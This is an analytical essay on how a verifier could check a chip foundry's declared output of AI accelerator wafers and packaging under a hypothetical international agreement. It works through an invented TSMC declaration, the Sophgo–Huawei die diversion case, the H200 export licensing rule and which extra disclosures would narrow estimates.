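Suppose an agreement required a full declaration, and TSMC submitted the one below for the third quarter of 2026. All the numbers except total revenue are invented. To keep the arithmetic simple, every accelerator is the size of a Blackwell, with 15 to a logic wafer and 15 to a CoWoS wafer, and TSMC packages the dies in the same quarter it makes them.

| Item | Total | For AI accelerators |
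|---|---|---|
| 3 nm wafers sold | 620,000 | 140,000 |
| 5 nm wafers sold | 640,000 | 100,000 |
| CoWoS wafers processed | 250,000 | 240,000 |
| Accelerators finished | – | 3.6 million |
| Revenue | $46.72 billion | $9.5 billion |

A verifier can run four tests on it, starting with the easiest.

One test is whether the totals add up. Declared revenue has to equal both the revenue in TSMC's accounts and the sum of the three monthly reports. The products at each node have to add up to the node's total, and four quarterly declarations have to add up to the annual one. The invented declaration passes, but so would any declaration whose author had copied the published revenue and chosen the other figures to match.

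The declared number of accelerator wafers has to fit within the node's total output. TSMC's declared total of 620,000 wafers at 3 nm is within the 500,000 to 700,000 it plausibly sold. Accelerators take 23% of the declared total, which leaves 480,000 wafers for phones, computers and servers. If TSMC declared 600,000 accelerator wafers instead, only 20,000 would remain for Apple, Qualcomm, MediaTek and other customers, so this test can detect overstatement. It can't detect understatement, which is how a company would hide output, because a lower accelerator count always leaves more room for other chips. Overstatement could still benefit a company if an agreement set future quotas from past production.

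The declaration implies believable wafer prices. Revenue was about $13.26 billion at 3 nm and about $11.25 billion at 5 nm, so the average prices per wafer would be $21,400 and $17,600. At those prices, and at $17,000 per CoWoS wafer, the declared accelerators would bring in $8.8 billion. The other $0.7 billion of AI revenue would have to come from HBM controllers, masks and testing, which is also believable.

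Outside estimates of CoWoS capacity imply between 242,000 and 291,000 wafers for the quarter, and the declared 250,000 is in that range. 240,000 of the declared wafers are enough to package 3.6 million accelerators.

### Which false declarations pass

The cases below assume that the declaration is false. In most of them, it misstates output by 60,000 wafers at 3 nm, enough for 900,000 accelerators.

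| What is false or missing | Totals | Room in the node | Revenue per wafer | Packaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 wafers and the revenue from them | Fails | Passes | Passes | Doubtful |
| 60,000 wafers, with revenue unchanged | Passes | Passes | Passes | Doubtful |
| 60,000 accelerator wafers labeled as server CPUs | Passes | Passes | Passes | Doubtful |
| The end customer | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
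| Dies from 60,000 wafers in storage | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Dies from 60,000 wafers packaged by another company | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The figures clearly expose only the crudest under-declaration, one that omits both the wafers and the revenue from them. The missing wafers and their packaging are worth about $2.3 billion, so declared revenue would be $44.4 billion, while the accounts showed $46.7 billion.

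If TSMC left its reported revenue unchanged and declared 560,000 wafers at 3 nm, the implied price per wafer would rise to $23,700. That price is still believable, because estimates for the quarter go up to about $26,500. The declaration could omit 120,000 wafers, enough for 1.8 million accelerators, before the implied price became hard to defend. A verifier who knew the true average price to within 2% would reduce that margin to about 12,000 wafers.

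Packaging makes this kind of understatement harder. If TSMC also left out the 60,000 CoWoS wafers, it would declare 190,000, at least 50,000 below its estimated capacity, even though packaging was in short supply. It could avoid this gap by declaring all 250,000 CoWoS wafers and only 2.7 million accelerators. That is about 11 accelerators per wafer, roughly what a mix of 3.5-reticle and 5.5-reticle packages would give, so a verifier would need to know the package sizes to detect the understatement.

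Declared AI revenue would fall to $7.2 billion, leaving $24.6 billion for everything else in high-performance computing, about twice its quarterly average for 2025. Accelerator revenue would have grown by only about a third over the same period. That is very hard to believe during an AI boom, but nothing TSMC publishes would disprove it until the chairman gave the year's AI share in January.

Relabeling is harder to detect because it leaves the wafer counts, the prices and the size of the HPC platform correct. The same low AI revenue would still look odd, and so would the packaging, since accelerators would account for only 72% of CoWoS wafers, compared with about 87% in 2025. TSMC could keep that share at 87% by relabeling only 22,500 of the CoWoS wafers, enough for about 340,000 accelerators.

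Some labels are ambiguous even when the reporting is honest. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how Nvidia got around the first US limits on chip exports to China. Nvidia builds electrical fuses into its chips so that it can switch off defective parts. It blew fuses on finished A100 accelerators to lower their interconnect speed below the legal threshold, then sold them as A800s. The wafers for the two products were therefore identical. If an agreement defined AI chips by a performance threshold, a foundry could not report how many it had made until someone decided which fuses to blow.

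Storage and outside packaging are different because every number in the declaration can be true. Suppose TSMC made 60,000 more accelerator wafers than the table shows, in place of wafers for other products, and sold the dies without packaging them. The declared 3.6 million finished accelerators would still be correct. If the declaration listed all 300,000 accelerator wafers, the verifier could calculate that, at 15 accelerators per wafer, they should have produced 4.5 million. But TSMC could explain the gap by claiming that 48% of its dies worked rather than 60%, which is well within the range that outsiders consider possible for Blackwell.

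TSMC would also carry unsold dies as inventory, valued at cost. At its average margin, 60,000 wafers would add roughly NT$14 billion. That increase would stand out in finished goods but not in work in process, which grew by more than that in the first three months of 2026. If the designer took the dies, they would be in the designer's inventory instead.

For dies that went to another packaging company, the verifier would also need that company's declaration. As a rough guide to how many companies this could involve, the foundry rule's original list of approved packaging and testing firms has 24 names, including Amkor, ASE, Intel, Samsung and TSMC itself.

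Hidden output is often easier to detect in the designers' accounts than in TSMC's. The hidden 900,000 accelerators are worth $2.3 billion to TSMC, but at $6,400 each they cost the designer about $5.8 billion to produce and would sell for much more. The designers' accounts are much less useful for Google and Amazon than for Nvidia and AMD, because Google and Amazon mainly use their chips themselves and don't have to report a sale.

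### The dies that reached Huawei

A real case of a hidden customer came to light in 2024, when TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B from the Chinese technology company Huawei and found a die made by TSMC. The 910B was then the most advanced AI accelerator that a Chinese company was mass-producing. The United States had barred TSMC from making chips for Huawei, and TSMC says it has not supplied Huawei since September 2020. The die matched a design that TSMC had been making for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. According to Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025), a Reuters story, TSMC then stopped shipping to Sophgo, which denied any business relationship with Huawei. The US government put Sophgo on its restricted trade list in January 2025.

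Estimates of the quantity differ. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at RAND, told Reuters that TSMC had made nearly three million of the chips. In the SemiAnalysis article *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) estimated 2.9 million dies, worth about $500 million. The CSIS report, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*, attributes a figure of more than 2 million to government officials. The possible fine offers a rough check on the value. Reuters' sources expected a penalty of $1 billion or more, and the law allows up to twice the value of the transactions, which implies sales of at least $500 million.

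At an assumed $10,000 per 7 nm wafer, $500 million buys 50,000 wafers, each of which would have to yield 58 working dies to produce 2.9 million. If the die measures between 600 and 700 square millimeters, a wafer has room for 72 to 86 dies, so 67% to 81% of them would have to work. That yield is reasonable for 7 nm, which was a mature process by then, so the two SemiAnalysis figures are consistent. At the same 58 working dies per wafer, the lower figure of 2 million dies would require about 34,000 wafers, costing $340 million.

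TSMC's 7 nm revenue was about $3.2 billion in the fourth quarter of 2024, or 14% of its wafer revenue. The comparison below uses that quarter for scale, although TSMC had stopped the shipments by then.

| If TSMC sold the $500 million of wafers over | Sales per quarter | Share of 7 nm revenue | Effect on the node's share of wafer revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | $500 million | 15% | 2.2 percentage points |
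| One year | $125 million | 4% | 0.5 percentage points |
| Two years | $63 million | 2% | 0.3 percentage points |

Sales spread over a year or more could have been too small in each quarter to show up in the rounded node shares. Even a two-point jump in the 7 nm share in one quarter would only have shown that somebody was buying more 7 nm wafers.

No other published figure could have revealed the diversion either. TSMC made the wafers and Sophgo bought them, so the reported revenue was correct. The sales were far too small to put Sophgo on the list of customers that account for at least 10% of revenue. They presumably counted as revenue from China, which was also correct, since Sophgo is Chinese. Huawei received dies rather than finished accelerators, so the diversion would not have appeared in TSMC's packaging figures. Under an agreement, TSMC could have declared the exact number of wafers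 and named Sophgo as the customer in good faith.

TSMC had the chip's design, which outsiders lacked. Heim argued that the design was recognizably for AI and that TSMC should not have made the chip for any company headquartered in China. An inspector with access to TSMC's design files might have reached the same conclusion years earlier than a laboratory that had to wait for a finished Huawei product.

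The dies also show how long a stockpile can last. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, call them Huawei's "die bank" and estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend accelerators in 2024 and would ship 805,000 in 2025. Most of the 2025 accelerators were 910Cs, which need two dies each. The two years' shipments used roughly 2 million dies, some of which came from the Chinese foundry SMIC. So at least 900,000 of the 2.9 million dies, before any packaging losses, would still have been in storage more than a year after TSMC stopped deliveries. Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (October 2025) reported that TechInsights had also found TSMC dies in several 910C samples. A limit on new production would not have affected any of this stock.

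Huawei's memory purchases were easier to detect. In December 2024 the United States announced controls on HBM exports to China, with full compliance due by the end of the month. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung shipped 7 million HBM stacks to China between the announcement and the deadline. Epoch AI subtracts the four big accelerator designers' use from world HBM supply and finds that the unexplained share rose to about 38% in that quarter. The stockpile was visible because accelerators use nearly all HBM, whereas a 7 nm wafer can be used for hundreds of products. But the unexplained share also includes idle capacity and modeling errors, and it would have been hard to interpret without separate reports of the stockpiling.

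Regulators have since tried to close this route. The foundry rule was partly a response to the diversion, according to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*. It presumes that an advanced chip is subject to export controls unless a trusted designer or packaging firm vouches for it. It still let TSMC check some Chinese customers' designs itself and make the chips without a license. New US rules ended that on 19 November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). TSMC has halted affected orders at 16 nm and below unless the customer obtains a license. It also now scrutinizes customers' parent companies, major shareholders, packaging providers and shipping routes more closely, including for orders through foreign subsidiaries.

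These are the right things to check for a hidden customer, but none of them appears in TSMC's accounts. It is uncertain how well earlier checks worked. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues believed that Huawei was still using shell companies to get network switches and data-center CPUs from TSMC, some made on the more advanced 5 nm node.

### How far the figures can be trusted

TSMC's accounts were accurate in the Huawei case. A verifier also has to consider whether TSMC would falsify its accounts, which is more likely for some figures than for others.

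Total revenue is very hard to fake. To hide $2.3 billion of sales, TSMC would have to deceive its auditors and break securities law in both Taiwan and the United States, and its customers' payments and its own bank balances would still not match the revenue it reported. Investors could sue, and executives could go to prison. A few hundred thousand extra accelerators would hardly be worth those risks to the company, though a government that badly wanted them might accept the risks. Taiwan's government could also change the law that requires monthly revenue reports, but not the American rules that apply to TSMC's New York listing.

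Revenue categories are much easier to misstate than totals, because relabeling wafers doesn't change total revenue, profit or cash. Accounting standards require companies to break down their revenue but largely let them choose how. TSMC replaced its definition of AI revenue in January 2025 for what seem to be ordinary business reasons, and it could do so again after signing an agreement. A verifier would want the agreement to define the categories and to require TSMC to recalculate older figures whenever a definition changed.

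Spoken remarks are the weakest source because TSMC can stop making them without breaking any rule, just as it stopped giving growth rates for CoWoS capacity. Executives make these remarks to reassure investors and customers. If the remarks could also be used as evidence of a treaty violation, TSMC's lawyers would probably advise saying less. Relying on the figures for verification could therefore lead TSMC to stop disclosing some of them.

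This is less of a worry for the period before an agreement. TSMC published its figures for 2024 to 2026 when nobody was using them to check a declaration, so they are a fairly trustworthy baseline.

### The H200 rule

The US government already asks companies to account for foundry capacity. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) changed the rules for exporting Nvidia's H200, an older Hopper accelerator, and chips with similar or lower performance to China. The Bureau, which previously presumed it would refuse licenses for these exports, now considers them case by case if the exporter meets several conditions.

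One condition is that the exporter must certify, with supporting data, that making chips for China will not divert foundry capacity that would otherwise produce equally or more advanced chips for users in the United States. The exporter must also report how many units of the product it has shipped to American customers. The total computing power of the units exported to China may not exceed 50% of the total shipped for use in the United States. BIS promises to check the certifications routinely, by any method it considers appropriate.

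Epoch AI names this condition as one use for its component estimates. The same method gives a rough estimate of the wafers and memory a large order would need. An H200 has six HBM stacks and one GPU die, which is about the same size as each of Blackwell's two. With a 60% die yield, a logic wafer provides enough dies for about 36 H200s, and a CoWoS wafer holds about 26 working packages.

| One million H200s, made in one quarter | Wafers needed | Share of TSMC's estimated total, Q3 2026 |
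|---|---|---|
| 5 nm logic | 28,000 | 4% |
| CoWoS | 38,000 | 14% |

An exporter could fairly describe 4% of 5 nm wafers as minor, but would find it much harder to explain taking 14% of CoWoS capacity in a quarter when packaging was scarce. The rule refers to foundry capacity without saying whether that includes packaging, and it doesn't mention memory supply. The Bureau of Industry and Security used a broader phrase in its announcement, "global semiconductor production capacity", which might cover both.

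The estimates can show how much capacity an order uses, but the condition depends on who would otherwise have had that capacity. TSMC might have given it to an American accelerator designer, a phone company or nobody. Only TSMC's order book could show which, and TSMC is not the applicant. This hardly matters for chips that already exist. Nvidia reportedly had about 700,000 unsold H200s at the end of 2025, and it could export those without using new wafers.

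### Which added disclosures would help most

The next table shows how much several possible disclosures would narrow an estimate of accelerator output in the third quarter of 2026, measured in Blackwell equivalents. We calculated the figures as if TSMC had published the values in the invented declaration.

| If TSMC also published | Accelerators (millions) | What would still be uncertain |
|---|---|---|
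| Nothing more | 2.5–4.7 | CoWoS capacity, packages per wafer, share used for accelerators |
| Wafers sold at each node | 2.5–4.7 | The same |
| AI accelerator revenue each quarter | 2.8–4.2 | Die yield, revenue from other products |
| CoWoS wafers processed | 2.6–4.0 | Packages per wafer, share used for accelerators |
| CoWoS packages shipped | 3.3–3.8 | Share used for accelerators |

A count of finished packages would help most, because it would replace the capacity estimate, the package size and the packaging yield with a single number. The count would be more useful if TSMC separated packages with HBM from those without, since almost any large processor with HBM is an accelerator. TSMC would also have to report how many large dies it stored unpackaged or sent to other companies for packaging, which the package count would miss.

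Published wafer counts by node would not improve this estimate, but they would strengthen the test of revenue per wafer. A cheat could no longer explain missing wafers by claiming high prices, and would have to falsify the counts or relabel the wafers.

TSMC has good commercial reasons to refuse. If it published wafer counts, anyone could divide node revenue by them to get the average price. Every customer would bring that price to its next negotiation, and Samsung and Intel could use it to undercut TSMC. Package counts would give customers information about one another's orders. Nvidia probably used more than half of all CoWoS wafers in 2025. If TSMC had published the total, Nvidia could have subtracted its own orders and learned how much packaging its competitors had together. A quarterly count by package size could also reveal a new product before its launch. Customers trust TSMC with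 such information because it doesn't compete with them, and it would not want to weaken that trust.

Publishing the numbers a year late would reduce the harm, but a verifier would have to wait that long even if someone was building a secret cluster. Confidential reporting seems more practical. The foundry rule already requires chipmakers to report designer, product and quantity, so a form and a channel exist. Extending that duty to the approved designers would cover Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon with little extra work, because TSMC must already know these quantities to invoice its customers. But the reports go only to the US government, and other parties to an agreement would probably want an international body to receive them.

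Even complete reports would have listed Sophgo as the buyer of Huawei's dies. A verifier could catch that only by following the chips after they leave TSMC, or by buying finished accelerators and taking them apart, as TechInsights did.
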